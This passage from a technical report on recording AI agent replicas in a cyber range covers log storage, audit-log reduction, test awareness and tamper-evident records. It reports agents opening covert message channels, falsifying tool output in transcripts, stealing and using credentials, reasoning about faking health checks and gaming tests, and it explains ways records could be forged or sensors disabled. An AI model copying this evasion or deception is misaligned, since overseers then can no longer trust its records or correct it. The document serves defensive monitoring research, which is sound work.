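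A better test would restart replica 17 from a copy saved just before the listing, with the name present in some runs and absent in others. Models behave partly at random, so each version needs many runs. Suppose replica 17 changes only its own file name in 15 of 20 runs with the name present and in 14 of 20 with it absent. The name then made little difference, even though the write and read are correctly paired. The test requires a snapshot of the machine, the model's conversation and every service the replica uses, so it is practical only for a few important exchanges.

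The agents' own accounts of who influenced whom can be wrong. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR thinks this agent did not fully understand that its own posts had inspired the others.

The pair is even weaker evidence of intent. Replica 17 may have listed `/tools` only to look for a compiler, whatever replica 4 meant by the directory. Some messages are posted without a decision at the time. METR classified about 3,100 messages from July 7–13 as automatic logs, such as those from scripts that agents had left running to watch for certain events. To find the intent behind a script's message, an analyst has to trace the process records back to the command that started the script, then read what the replica wrote in its transcript just before that command.

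## How much storage does complete recording need, and what can be dropped?

The storage that each kind of record needs, in bytes, is

*S* = *r* × *b* × *T* × *c* / *k*

where *r* is the number of records per second, *b* the average size of a record in bytes, *T* the length of the run in seconds, *c* the number of copies and *k* the compression ratio (4 if compression makes the data four times smaller). For packets, *r* × *b* is simply the traffic in bytes per second.

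The 72-hour illustrative run lasts 259,200 seconds. One uncompressed copy of its records would take up the following space, under some rough assumptions:

| Record | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 5 Mbit/s for each replica | 3.24 TB |
| Host events | 2,000 a second for each replica, 500 bytes each | 5.18 TB |
| Service logs | 5 requests a second for each replica, 1,000 bytes each | 0.03 TB |
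| Hourly snapshots | 100 GB at the start, then 1 GB of changes an hour | 0.17 TB |
| Transcripts | 10 million tokens for each replica, 4 bytes each | Under 0.001 TB |
| All records | | 8.62 TB |

Some choices would add to this. If traffic is spread evenly over the 60 combinations of replica and service, half of it crosses both virtual switches and is recorded twice, so the capture grows to 4.86 TB before duplicates are removed. A proxy that saves every request and reply in full could add about another 3 TB, because nearly all the traffic goes to the services. Saving a complete copy of the 100 GB every hour, instead of only the changes, would take 7.2 TB.

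Storage prices depend on the supplier and on how quickly the data has to be available. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, two copies of the 8.62 TB would cost about $430 a month.

### What earlier test ranges produced

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Transparent Computing from 2015 to 2019. Some teams built host recorders, and others used the records to find simulated attacks. In *Scalable Transparency Architecture for Research Collaboration (STARC)*, Griffith, Kong and colleagues (2020) describe the test range they operated for the programme. In the fifth trial, 24 machines produced less than 2 TB of records in three weeks. Griffith and colleagues give the rate as 2.5 MB per machine per day, but they must mean gigabytes, because they calculate from this rate that 1,000 machines would need more than 425 TB for six months.

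Two studies of how to shrink audit logs also report log volumes. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues) uses data from Transparent Computing and from the team's own laboratory servers. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) collects figures from earlier work.

| Source | Machine | Host records per day |
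|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | Average of 24 machines | 2.5 GB |
| Hossain and colleagues | File server with a dozen users | 1.0 GB |
| Hossain and colleagues | Linux desktop | 0.9 GB |
| Michael and colleagues | Workstations | About 1 GB |
| Michael and colleagues | Web servers | 3–33 GB |
| Illustrative range | One replica | 86 GB |

The assumption for the illustrative range is therefore probably much too high. At 2.5 GB a day, the 20 replicas would produce only 150 GB of host records in 72 hours. The assumed record size is realistic, since the file server's audit log used about 465 bytes per event. The difference comes from the event rate, since the file server averaged only 24 events a second.

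Agents that compile software or search whole disks may well be busier than office workers. The two busiest recorders in Griffith and colleagues' tests before the first trial reached 1.8 and 2.0 MB a second, about twice the assumed average. A one-hour pilot with a few replicas would give a better estimate than any of these figures. Until then, the operators should plan for the high figure, since spare disk space costs little and a full disk could stop the recording mid-run.

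The choice of recorder also greatly affects storage. At 2,000 events a second, eAudit's 17-byte records would need 0.18 TB, and the Linux audit system's 850-byte records would need 8.8 TB. In one scenario of the first DARPA trial, the six recording systems produced between 14 million and 2.3 billion records. They monitored different platforms, so these counts are not a fair comparison of their efficiency, but they do show that borrowing a figure from another range is risky.

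The largest public collection comes from a follow-up project. DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)* describes three days of tests at the National Cyber Range, with 500 to 1,000 simulated office computers. *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023) reports over 17 billion events from about 500 of them. The illustrative range would produce 10.4 billion events from 20 replicas, another sign that its assumed rate is high.

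Fraunhofer FKIE's catalogue entry *OpTC* lists an unpacked size of 1 TB for six days of running time. One terabyte divided by 17 billion events is only 59 bytes per event, so the files were probably still compressed, or the two figures cover different parts of the data. The catalogue's entry for the third Transparent Computing trial, *DARPA TC3*, lists a packed size of 115 GB for eight days. Sizes of published datasets are hard to use for planning unless the publisher also states the format and the number of machines.

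Anyone who plans to share a range's records should also keep the originals. According to *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), the OpTC dataset is available only in a processed form, without the operating system's original logs. The times in OpTC's official attack list often differ by seconds from those in the data, so researchers could not simply look up each attack by its listed time.

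Packet volumes depend even more on what the machines do. *The DARPA SearchLight dataset of application network traffic* (Ardi, Aubry and colleagues, 2022) describes about 750 GB of captures from some 2,000 experiments with video streaming, video calls and online documents, or about 375 MB per experiment. At 5 Mbit/s, one replica would produce six times that much every hour. An agent that mostly sends short commands would produce far less than this hourly volume, but one that keeps downloading disk images could produce more.

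The collector also has to write data as fast as it arrives, about 33 MB a second on average under the original assumptions. Griffith and colleagues more than doubled their servers' throughput by letting the operating system decide when to write to disk, instead of forcing a write after every 10,000 messages. A server crash could then lose records still in memory, so they relied on a second copy on another server. The sending program can also limit throughput. Their Python client sent only 1.6 MB a second, which would leave little room for bursts from a sensor that averages 1 MB a second.

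### What each way of saving space could lose

| Method | Effect in the illustrative range | Write–read pairs that could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| More compact storage of host events | 5.18 TB becomes about 0.65 TB | None, if no field is left out |
| Storing identical files once | Depends on how often replicas download the same files | None, if every transfer keeps its own log entry |
| Cutting 1,500-byte packets to 200 bytes | 3.24 TB becomes 0.43 TB | Those whose content no other record contains |
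| Full content for shared services only | Little, because most traffic goes to them | Those through a service that nobody listed |
| Deleting records after 24 hours unless an alert occurs | 8.62 TB becomes about 2.9 TB | Those whose write is more than 24 hours old when the alert comes |
| Merging redundant host events, with compact storage | 5.18 TB becomes about 0.15 TB | Repeated exchanges, and some direct ones |

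Compression can reduce storage before any data is dropped. Hossain and colleagues designed a storage format that was on average eight times smaller than the original logs and kept roughly the same information, and ordinary compression could shrink it further. When an analyst later searches the data, decompression can slow the analysis considerably, according to *LESS* (2024), a paper on log storage. Compression saves almost no space on encrypted packets, because encrypted data looks random.

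The collector can also safely store identical files once, as long as it keeps a log entry for each download. If all 20 replicas download the same 500 MB set of tools, keeping one copy and 20 log entries saves 9.5 GB. The collector has to rebuild and decrypt the files before comparing them, because the same file produces different encrypted packets each time. It shouldn't combine repeated log entries, though. Forty identical requests may come from a program stuck in a loop, but an agent could also be using the number of requests to send a message.

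Truncated packets keep their addresses, times and sizes. Truncation would also preserve most name lookups in full, because they are short, and the start of an unencrypted request. An encrypted request would usually become unreadable, even with the keys. Truncation therefore makes sense only for traffic whose content a proxy has already saved.

Keeping full content only for shared services works better in ranges where each replica attacks its own copy of the targets, as in AgentCyberRange. If 80% of the traffic went to these private targets, keeping only flow records for that traffic would reduce the capture from 3.24 TB to about 0.65 TB. But a private machine may not stay private. If replica 4 started a web server and replica 9 found it, the flow records would show that the two had connected but not what they sent. The rule should therefore list the few destinations that get only flow records,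 and the range should record everything else in full.

Host events allow a similar saving. If replicas run on separate virtual machines that share no disk, one replica's reads of its own system files cannot form a pair with another replica's writes. Reads made up 72% of the events on Hossain and colleagues' Linux desktop. But dropping such reads would make it harder to find out what a replica did with a file after downloading it.

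Short retention with a trigger works only if an alert comes before the relevant records are deleted. For example, replica 4 makes an upload in hour 10 that replica 17 downloads in hour 31. With 24-hour retention, the collector deletes the record of the upload in hour 34, so an alert would have to come within three hours of the download. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first message and the alert that led the security responders to the board. A range could keep service logs and all changes for the whole run and apply short retention only to the bulky packet contents, but a 72-hour run is short enough to keep in full until the analysis is finished.

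### Merging redundant audit events

Security researchers have worked extensively on methods for reducing host logs. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, says it is almost impossible to remove data without losing some of its meaning. The loss matters if the analyst needs the missing information, and most of these methods assume that the analyst is tracing an ordinary attack.

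Causality-preserving reduction deletes the record of a program's second write to a file if the program read nothing between the two writes. The program had received no new information, so the second write adds nothing to the trace of an attack. But the records do not contain the text, and the two writes may have been different messages. Suppose replica 4 starts a script that writes "help needed" to a shared file at 10:00 and "solved, stop looking" at 10:20, and replica 9 reads the file at 10:30. The reduced log still links the two replicas, but it matches the read to the 10:00 message instead of the 10:20 one.

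Hossain and colleagues go further and keep only enough events to show which objects could have affected which others. They give combined events a time range instead of separate times. The version that preserves all such dependencies reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, and a more aggressive version reduced it by a factor of 9.2. Causality-preserving reduction achieved a factor of 1.8 on the same data.

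In the paper's example, one process writes to a log file and to a pipe, and a second process reads the pipe and writes to the same log file. The aggressive version of the method deletes the record of the second process's write, because the file already depended on the same outside sources through the first process. If the two processes belonged to different replicas, the remaining record would no longer show that the second replica had written to the file.

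Other methods rely on different shortcuts:

- LogGC deletes the history of temporary files that no other program used. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) reports that it removes 93% of the log on client machines and 97% on servers. In a range, replica 4 could create an empty file called `answer-is-7`, wait for replica 9 to list the directory, and delete the file. Replica 9 never opened it, so LogGC could remove the only record of the message.
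- ProTracer logs writes and attaches to each one a list of what the program had read. If a replica reads a note and writes nothing afterwards, the read never appears. The method can also backfire. A program that reads 100 files and then writes 100 times could produce 10,000 entries instead of 200, unless the system can tell which reads mattered to which writes.
- LogApprox, which Michael and colleagues developed, learns patterns in the names of the files that a program normally uses and replaces similar names with the pattern. In a range this could erase messages hidden in names. The directory names in which OpenAI's agents sent files are exactly the kind of repetitive list that such a system would try to shorten.

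Published savings vary widely. Michael and colleagues rebuilt LogGC from its description and removed only 38% of the events in one dataset. A likely explanation from Hossain and colleagues is that LogGC's best results require changes to the monitored programs, and ordinary system logs lack the information those changes provide.

The two groups also measured the safety of reduction differently, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be true. Hossain and colleagues counted the objects that an investigator could still identify. They investigated five attacks with and without their reductions and identified exactly the same files, processes and connections. Michael and colleagues counted the events that survived when they tested reduction methods on six attacks, and found that some reduced logs kept as little as 7.3% of the evidence about the attacker. Counting events is closer to what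 a range needs, because the number and order of exchanges are part of the result in a study of coordination.

Michael and colleagues also recommend a separate standard for cases where programs may use hidden channels such as timing. Any event might then carry information through its timing, so they treat every deleted event as a possible loss. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) also objects that pruning may remove the file reads and writes needed to detect ransomware. A range can still use these reductions to build a smaller copy for searches, as long as it keeps the original log.

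### Should a range keep everything or select early?

Supporters of keeping everything can point to how investigators found the channels at OpenAI. METR searched the transcripts for communication outside the main message board, but that search missed the messages in property fields. They turned up by accident in a different search, for attempts to delete or edit messages. If OpenAI had kept only the data that matched the first search, that channel might never have been discovered.

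When OpenAI selected records by their apparent relevance, its first set of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. Repeating a run would not reliably recover deleted records, because models behave partly at random.

People who favor selecting early point out that stored data is useless if nobody reads it. METR's bill for roughly 1,300 transcripts was about $400,000, or about $300 each. At that rate, reading the illustrative range's 20 transcripts would cost about $6,000, which is more than storing two copies of everything for a year. Even with that budget, METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of its 12 full searches, and its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Michael and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple search for the cause of an event in a large log could take days.

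Having a language model read all the host events would be far more expensive. At four bytes per token, 5.18 TB is about 1.3 trillion tokens, which would cost $1.3 million to read once at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. That reading would take 54 hours at 400 million tokens a minute, the rate OpenAI eventually allowed METR.

Having AI agents read more of the records doesn't guarantee a reliable analysis. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. METR's analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check the first one's work, said the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. Another analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A smaller, better organised set of records would give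 human researchers more time to check such claims.

For a range of this size, keeping everything is the better policy, because researchers can choose what to read first without deleting the rest. The service logs take only 0.03 TB, and an ordinary program can join them into write–read pairs without a language model. Researchers can then read the transcripts around those pairs and go back to the packets and host events when something doesn't fit. They should also read a random sample of the remaining records, or they will find only the channels they expected.

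At a larger scale, operators would have to drop some data. If 1,200 replicas ran for 30 days at the original assumed rates, their packets and host events would total about 5,000 TB, and storing one copy would cost about $126,000 a month. Repeated copies of packages and the contents of traffic to private targets are good candidates to drop first, because losing them removes the fewest possible pairs. Records of changes to shared services and reads from them should be dropped last.

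### Stored credentials and harmful code

A complete record also contains dangerous material. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board after finding them on the internet. Agents also shared code for breaking into systems and for faking the output of their own tools. Anyone with a copy of the board would have had all of this, and every extra backup is another place it could leak from.

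If a credential belongs to a real system outside the range, the operators should tell the owner at once so the owner can replace it. Deleting the credential from the archive does not help if other replicas have already copied it. The operators can also scan new records for credentials automatically, but the scan has to cover rebuilt files, since a key split across ten directory names would not look like a key in any of them.

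The operators can make a working copy in which a code replaces each credential. They calculate the code from the credential and a secret key, so the same password always gets the same code, but nobody without the key can test guesses against it. Blacking out every credential would lose evidence. If replica 4 posts a password and replica 17 uses it, the matching password links the two events. The original stays encrypted, and only a few people have access to it.

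Harmful code needs similar care. The archive should store it in encrypted files that cannot run, and analysts should open it only on machines without network access. Antivirus software on the collector should report suspicious files without deleting them, because they may be the most important evidence. A commercial language model may refuse to read such material. METR had trouble with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

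Messages can affect an AI analyst even if they contain no code. The agents wrote many of them to persuade other agents to join in, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might make its own analysis agents more likely to collude. Analysis agents should therefore work on a read-only copy, in a sandbox with no route to the range or the internet, and without access to the original credentials.

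## Can agents notice or alter the instrumentation, and what protects the record?

A replica that finds out how the range records it may behave differently or try to change the records. The instruments inside its virtual machine are the easiest to find. A host sensor runs as a process or a program in the kernel, and an administrator can list both. A decrypting proxy needs a certificate that the machine trusts, and the issuer's name may reveal the proxy. A setting that makes programs save their encryption keys is visible to those programs. Recording can also cause delays, especially when a sensor's buffer fills. Packet capture at the virtual switch leaves a replica much less to find.

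None of these signs proves that researchers are watching, because companies put similar sensors and proxies on ordinary office computers.

An instrument's actions can also reveal it. During the OpenAI incident, some agents left scripts that would report to the message board when another program read a certain file. METR calls these scripts trip-wires and counted 351 messages connected with them. One trip-wire revealed the beginning of the exact command that ran the automatic scorer, but the agent that set it had already submitted its task, so only the other agents could benefit. In a range with a working message channel, one agent's discovery may therefore inform all the others. If each of 20 replicas had a 5% chance of finding a sensor independently, the chance that at least one would find it would be 64%.

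### How often models recognise a test

Most research on this question is about whether models know they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use much more accurately than chance. It also reports UK AISI figures for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone counting only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

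Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

These internal methods may not be reliable. To test them, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple classifiers and two other kinds of tool on the model's internal activity before it wrote the symbol. None consistently predicted the symbol better than chance. This result may not carry over to a cyber range, because the model was artificially trained to behave this way and, on the two benchmarks in which it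 acted as an agent, it used the symbol at most 1.1% of the time unless the prompt told it that it was being tested. Still, range operators should not treat a transcript that doesn't mention a test, or a negative result from such a tool, as evidence that a replica suspected nothing.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of a test. Almost all the models mentioned testing more often and gave less biased answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it would mention tests less. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often.

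Other researchers have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, remarks about testing hardly changed the benchmark answers of several open models. In the other, by Aranguri and Bloom, such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models and benchmarks. What the researchers changed also matters, because a model may still recognize that it is being tested after a remark is deleted from its reasoning, whereas a sentence added to the prompt gives it new information.

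*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### A test and a sensor are different things to notice

In a cyber range, most replicas probably know that they are in a test, because their task is to break into a network and bring back a marker. OpenAI's agents certainly knew, since they discussed the published paper about ExploitGym and argued about how the scorer worked. Replicas can still differ in what they believe about particular records and who reads them.

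Such a belief can affect agents' behavior even if it is wrong. In the incident, many agents wanted to change their transcripts because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. At least 20% of the agents in METR's set clearly expressed this interest, and an earlier estimate using looser criteria was about 50%. Yet the agents described these plans openly in their chain of thought, which OpenAI recorded. METR isn't sure why they seemed to think the scorer would not read it.

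Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested the effect of announcing a record. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one visible test contradicted the instructions, so that the model could pass only by cheating. He then ran the same 60 tasks again with one sentence added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task:

| Sentence added | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
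|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The last sentence had the largest effect, although it mentions no observer. The notices may therefore have worked partly by reminding the model of a rule, and not only by making it expect to be caught. Ghosh says his data cannot separate the two effects.

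In a further experiment, he told the model that the session was recorded but also gave it a second command line, which he falsely described as unrecorded. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 with the recording notice alone and 24 with no notice, and it used the second command line for none of the four cheats. If the notice worked only through fear of detection, the cheating should have moved there. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a return to the original rate of cheating but only a 41% chance of detecting a rise half that size.

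This is a small study by one author, who tested one company's models on short tasks that each agent did alone. It gives good reason to think that a notice can suppress misconduct, but it doesn't show how a notice would affect messages between replicas.

### Should the sensors be hidden or disclosed?

The main argument for hiding sensors is that disclosing them can remove the behaviour the range exists to study. Ghosh's sentences eliminated 64% to 95% of the cheating. Replicas would also learn from a detailed notice which records to attack, much as OpenAI's agents concentrated on the transcripts they thought mattered.

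Operators can hide a sensor without lying by not mentioning it. A false assurance of privacy is worse than silence, even for research purposes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling a subject nobody is watching gives it information, and that the subject may doubt what it is told.

One argument for telling agents about the sensors is that hidden sensors may not stay hidden. If three replicas out of 20 find one and tell four others, the run contains both informed and uninformed replicas, and the operators may not know which are which. A notice would give every replica the same information. Sensors also become harder to keep secret over time, because published descriptions of a range can end up in the training data of later models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models that had learned how tests are designed seemed to score as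 safer, even if they never mentioned being tested.

To study spontaneous coordination, it is probably best to record outside the replicas' machines wherever possible, tell the replicas nothing false, and leave out the details of the recording. Some runs should include a notice about the recording for comparison. With or without a notice, the operators should design the record's protection to hold even if every replica has read a full description of the range.

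### A comparison that would measure the effect

An experiment could vary the visible sensors and the notice separately, which gives four kinds of run:

| | No notice | "Activity in this range is recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor visible inside the virtual machine | A | B |
| Sensor process and proxy certificate visible | C | D |

All four would use the same packet capture at the virtual switches and the same proxy log, and the operators would count write–read pairs from these records only. Otherwise the extra sensors in C and D might find more pairs because they record more. The proxy in A and B would use the service's own certificate, to keep the proxy's certificate out of them. Sensors also slow a machine down, so the hypervisor should give the machines in A and B slightly less processor time to match. Any remaining difference between A and C would then come from what the replicas could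 see.

The transcripts would show how often replicas in C and D looked for sensors or mentioned them. Comparing replicas that noticed a sensor with those that didn't would not isolate the effect of noticing, because replicas that explore more may be more likely to find both sensors and each other.

An experiment should use one fixed sentence for the notice, because its wording may affect how agents behave. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents and changed only what the agents were told about observers. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by 24–25% when they were told that people were monitoring them, 22% when told that an AI system was, and 18% when told that they had an audience that was not monitoring them. These differences in style do not show that the agents would follow rules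 more closely, but they suggest that even the identity of the observer can matter.

The operators should also run the four versions during the same weeks. When Ghosh repeated 20 of his tasks without a notice, the model cheated on 10 of them, compared with 6 the first time. That difference could be chance, or the model or its service could have changed.

The 20 replicas in a run can influence each other, so each run counts as one observation. Suppose replicas exchanged messages in 40% of runs without a notice and in 10% of runs with one. About 32 runs with a notice and 32 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 16 runs of each of the four kinds, or 1,280 replicas, assuming that visible sensors do not change the effect of the notice. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, the experiment would need more than 350 runs with a notice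 and as many without. The experiment could therefore detect a large effect, but most teams could not afford enough runs to rule out a small one.

### Did OpenAI's agents alter their transcripts?

The two main reports on the OpenAI incident seem to disagree about tampering:

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Clear evidence of altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see |
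| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7–13 | Training and evaluation runs of the models involved |
| Main limitation | Its classifier missed some cases, and subtle changes could be undetectable | OpenAI does not say which logs it means or how many attempts it found |

The alterations METR found were all small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". The method spread quickly, and by the end of July 9 at least 30 agents had used some version of it. METR looked for more ambitious uses and found none. It considers them unlikely because it would expect to have also seen some cases of intermediate severity.

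Both statements could be true if no grader or monitor read the altered transcripts, but OpenAI's statement would then not be very reassuring. METR says that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to check the transcripts, and OpenAI had mostly not applied its monitoring software to research runs.

The reports may instead mean different things by "affecting a log". The agents changed the result that a tool returned, and the log correctly stored that false result, so nobody had to edit a saved entry. METR also looked for later changes to saved entries and found many attempts but no successes. If OpenAI counts only changes to saved entries as affecting its logs, the two reports agree. This seems the most likely explanation, although neither report discusses the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

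The graders might also use a separate log that the agents could not influence. METR guesses that a grader would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, which makes this explanation less likely.

The period after July 13 remains uncertain. Agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems by July 19, and METR did not have the transcripts from those days.

An agent needs a reason to tamper and some idea of how. Ghosh ran 40 tasks in which the model could edit a transcript stored in its working folder. In half of them, he also told the model where the file was and that a reviewer would read it. The model never touched the file, so the true rate of tampering in that setting is probably below 9%. But it never looked for the file either, so this is weak evidence of what a model would do if it noticed the opportunity. OpenAI's agents had noticed an opportunity to tamper and had a strong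 reason to take it.

### Moving the record out of the replicas' reach

The most useful protection is to collect records outside the guest, which is the virtual machine or container where the replica's commands run. Many of OpenAI's agents found logs inside their containers and edited or deleted them. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism recorded those elsewhere.

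Outside collection also preserves changes that an agent later reverses. Ghosh's recorder ran on the host and signed a record of every tool call. In three runs, the model edited a test file so that the test would pass, ran the test, and restored the original file in its next call. The final files looked untouched, and only the outside record contained the edits.

Once information reaches an outside recorder, a replica cannot change it from inside its own machine, but the information may already have been false when it left. In METR's altered transcripts, for example, the agents had falsified the results before the outside mechanism stored them. Operators should therefore prefer records created outside the guest, such as packets copied at the virtual switch, to reports generated inside it and stored elsewhere.

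The next step is one-way transfer through a data diode, a link that can carry data in only one direction, for instance because one end has only a light source and the other only a light detector. Sensors can send records through it to the collector, but a replica cannot use it to read or delete what the collector holds. The collector also can't send back a request for a lost packet, so the sender should number each record and send it twice. Because losses often come in clusters, the two copies should be sent a few seconds apart. A diode doesn't stop a compromised sensor from sending false records or flooding the collector with useless ones.

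Each sensor also needs its own credential, which should only allow it to add records under its own name. Range administrators should have no account on the collector, and the range and the collector should not share a login system. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had reached tokens for the services that managed the company's cloud identities and stored its secrets. The agents might also have been able to reach a collector that relied on those services.

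If each sensor has its own credentials, a record signed with the key of replica 4's sensor must have come from someone who had that key. That could be replica 4 itself, if it has gained administrator access to its machine. Replica 4 could then forge records about its own machine, but not about replica 9's.

The collector should keep records in append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a set period. Someone who steals a sensor key then can't use it to erase records. The people who run the storage may still be able to override the restriction or replace the disks, and an outsider has only their word that they haven't.

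### A hash chain in three entries

A hash chain lets someone who does not fully trust the storage check whether anybody has changed an entry. Each entry has a hash, a checksum calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions AI agents may take, also includes the entry's sequence number in the calculation and uses the standard SHA-256 function.

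A much simpler function can show the principle. It adds the previous hash, the sequence number, the replica number and the number of bytes, multiplies the sum by 37, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| No. | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replica 4 uploads 36 bytes | (0 + 1 + 4 + 36) × 37 = 1,517 | 517 |
| 2 | Replica 17 downloads 36 bytes | (517 + 2 + 17 + 36) × 37 = 21,164 | 164 |
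| 3 | Replica 9 uploads 52 bytes | (164 + 3 + 9 + 52) × 37 = 8,436 | 436 |

Suppose an intruder later changes entry 2 to name replica 12 instead of replica 17. The entry's hash should now be 979, but the log still has 164, so a check finds the change. If the intruder replaces 164 with 979, entry 3's hash no longer matches. The intruder has to recalculate the hash of every later entry, which changes the last hash in the chain, entry 3's, from 436 to 591.

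The rewritten log is internally consistent, so someone who has only that log can't tell it was changed, but anyone who saved the number 436 can.

The toy function would be useless in practice because changing entry 2 to replica 12 and 41 bytes would give the same total and therefore the same hash. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

A digital signature makes a log harder to rewrite, because anyone can calculate a hash but only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. Ghosh removed four records from a signed log and corrected its list of hashes, and the log still failed verification. The key has to stay where the replicas cannot reach it.

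*NovaFabric* (2026) describes two older improvements. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for machines that an attacker might take over. In such schemes, the machine regularly calculates a new key from the old one, which it then erases, so an attacker who takes over the machine gets only the current key and cannot forge entries from before the takeover. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so that checking one entry does not require going through the whole log. Checking one of the illustrative range's 10.4 billion host events this way would take about 34 hashes.

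Operators can also delete dangerous material without breaking a hash chain. aiAuthZ encrypts sensitive content and stores it separately, and each entry's hash covers a checksum of that content. If operators erase the content, they can still verify the rest of the chain. A range could remove a leaked password this way and keep proof that a replica posted something at that time.

### A valid chain can contain false entries

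A hash chain can show that an entry was altered after it was recorded, but not whether the entry was accurate in the first place. If replica 4 had uploaded 80 bytes and a compromised sensor had reported 36, the chain would have protected the wrong number. If the sensor had reported nothing, the chain would have continued with the next event.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in records of an agent's activity. A hash chain over the agent framework's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the framework revealed all 28. The paper argues that no signature or independent checkpoint is enough by itself, because an action that never entered the log changes nothing that these methods check.

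Designers of such systems often say this themselves. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, guarantees that nobody can change recorded events unnoticed, but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

### Anchors, sequence numbers and heartbeats

In the three-entry example, the number 436 was useful only because somebody had kept it where the intruder couldn't change it. Sending the latest hash to such a place is called anchoring. The place could be a partner organisation, a public log or a timestamp service that signs the hash together with the time.

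The outside party has to be independent of both the operators and the replicas. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when whoever runs a system also controls its append-only log, others still have to trust them. For the operators' own research, a partner team with a separate account may be enough. If a company wants to convince regulators or other researchers, the anchor should be outside the company.

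An anchor proves that the log up to that point existed by then and has not changed since, but it does not protect newer entries. If the collector anchors its hash every ten minutes, an intruder who controls the collector can rewrite up to ten minutes of records without contradicting an anchor. The 72-hour run would need 432 anchors, and their SHA-256 hashes would take up less than 14 kilobytes, so the operators could easily anchor every minute instead. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the records, and the operators can send them out through a separate one-way link.

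Sequence numbers show when a record is missing, such as when the collector has records 811 and 813 from replica 4's sensor but not 812. Each sensor should number its own records, because a single count at the collector would include only those that arrived. A sensor that stops completely leaves no such gap, so it looks the same as a sensor with nothing to record.

A heartbeat is a short message that a sensor sends at fixed intervals, even if nothing has happened. It should include the sensor's latest record number and its count of dropped events. If replica 4's sensor sends one every ten seconds and the collector receives none for 30 seconds, the operators know roughly when the sensor or its connection failed.

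Heartbeats show only that something with the sensor's key is still sending messages. METR found that OpenAI's agents reasoned about faking the company's automatic health checks, so a replica that controlled its machine might keep the heartbeats going after disabling the sensor. A sensor can also leave out an event before numbering it. The numbers and heartbeats would then look normal, so only a record from somewhere else could reveal the omission.

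### How independent layers expose a false record

To hide an exchange, a replica would have to change every record of it in a consistent way. If it changes only one, the others contradict it:

| False or missing record | Records that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Replica 4's transcript shows that a download failed | The proxy log has a successful reply, and the packet capture shows its size |
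| Replica 4's host sensor reports no connections | The capture at the virtual switch has packets from its address |
| The repository's log has no entry for an upload | The proxy log has the upload, and the next snapshot contains the file |
| The proxy log has no entry for a request | The packet capture has a connection to the proxy with no matching request |

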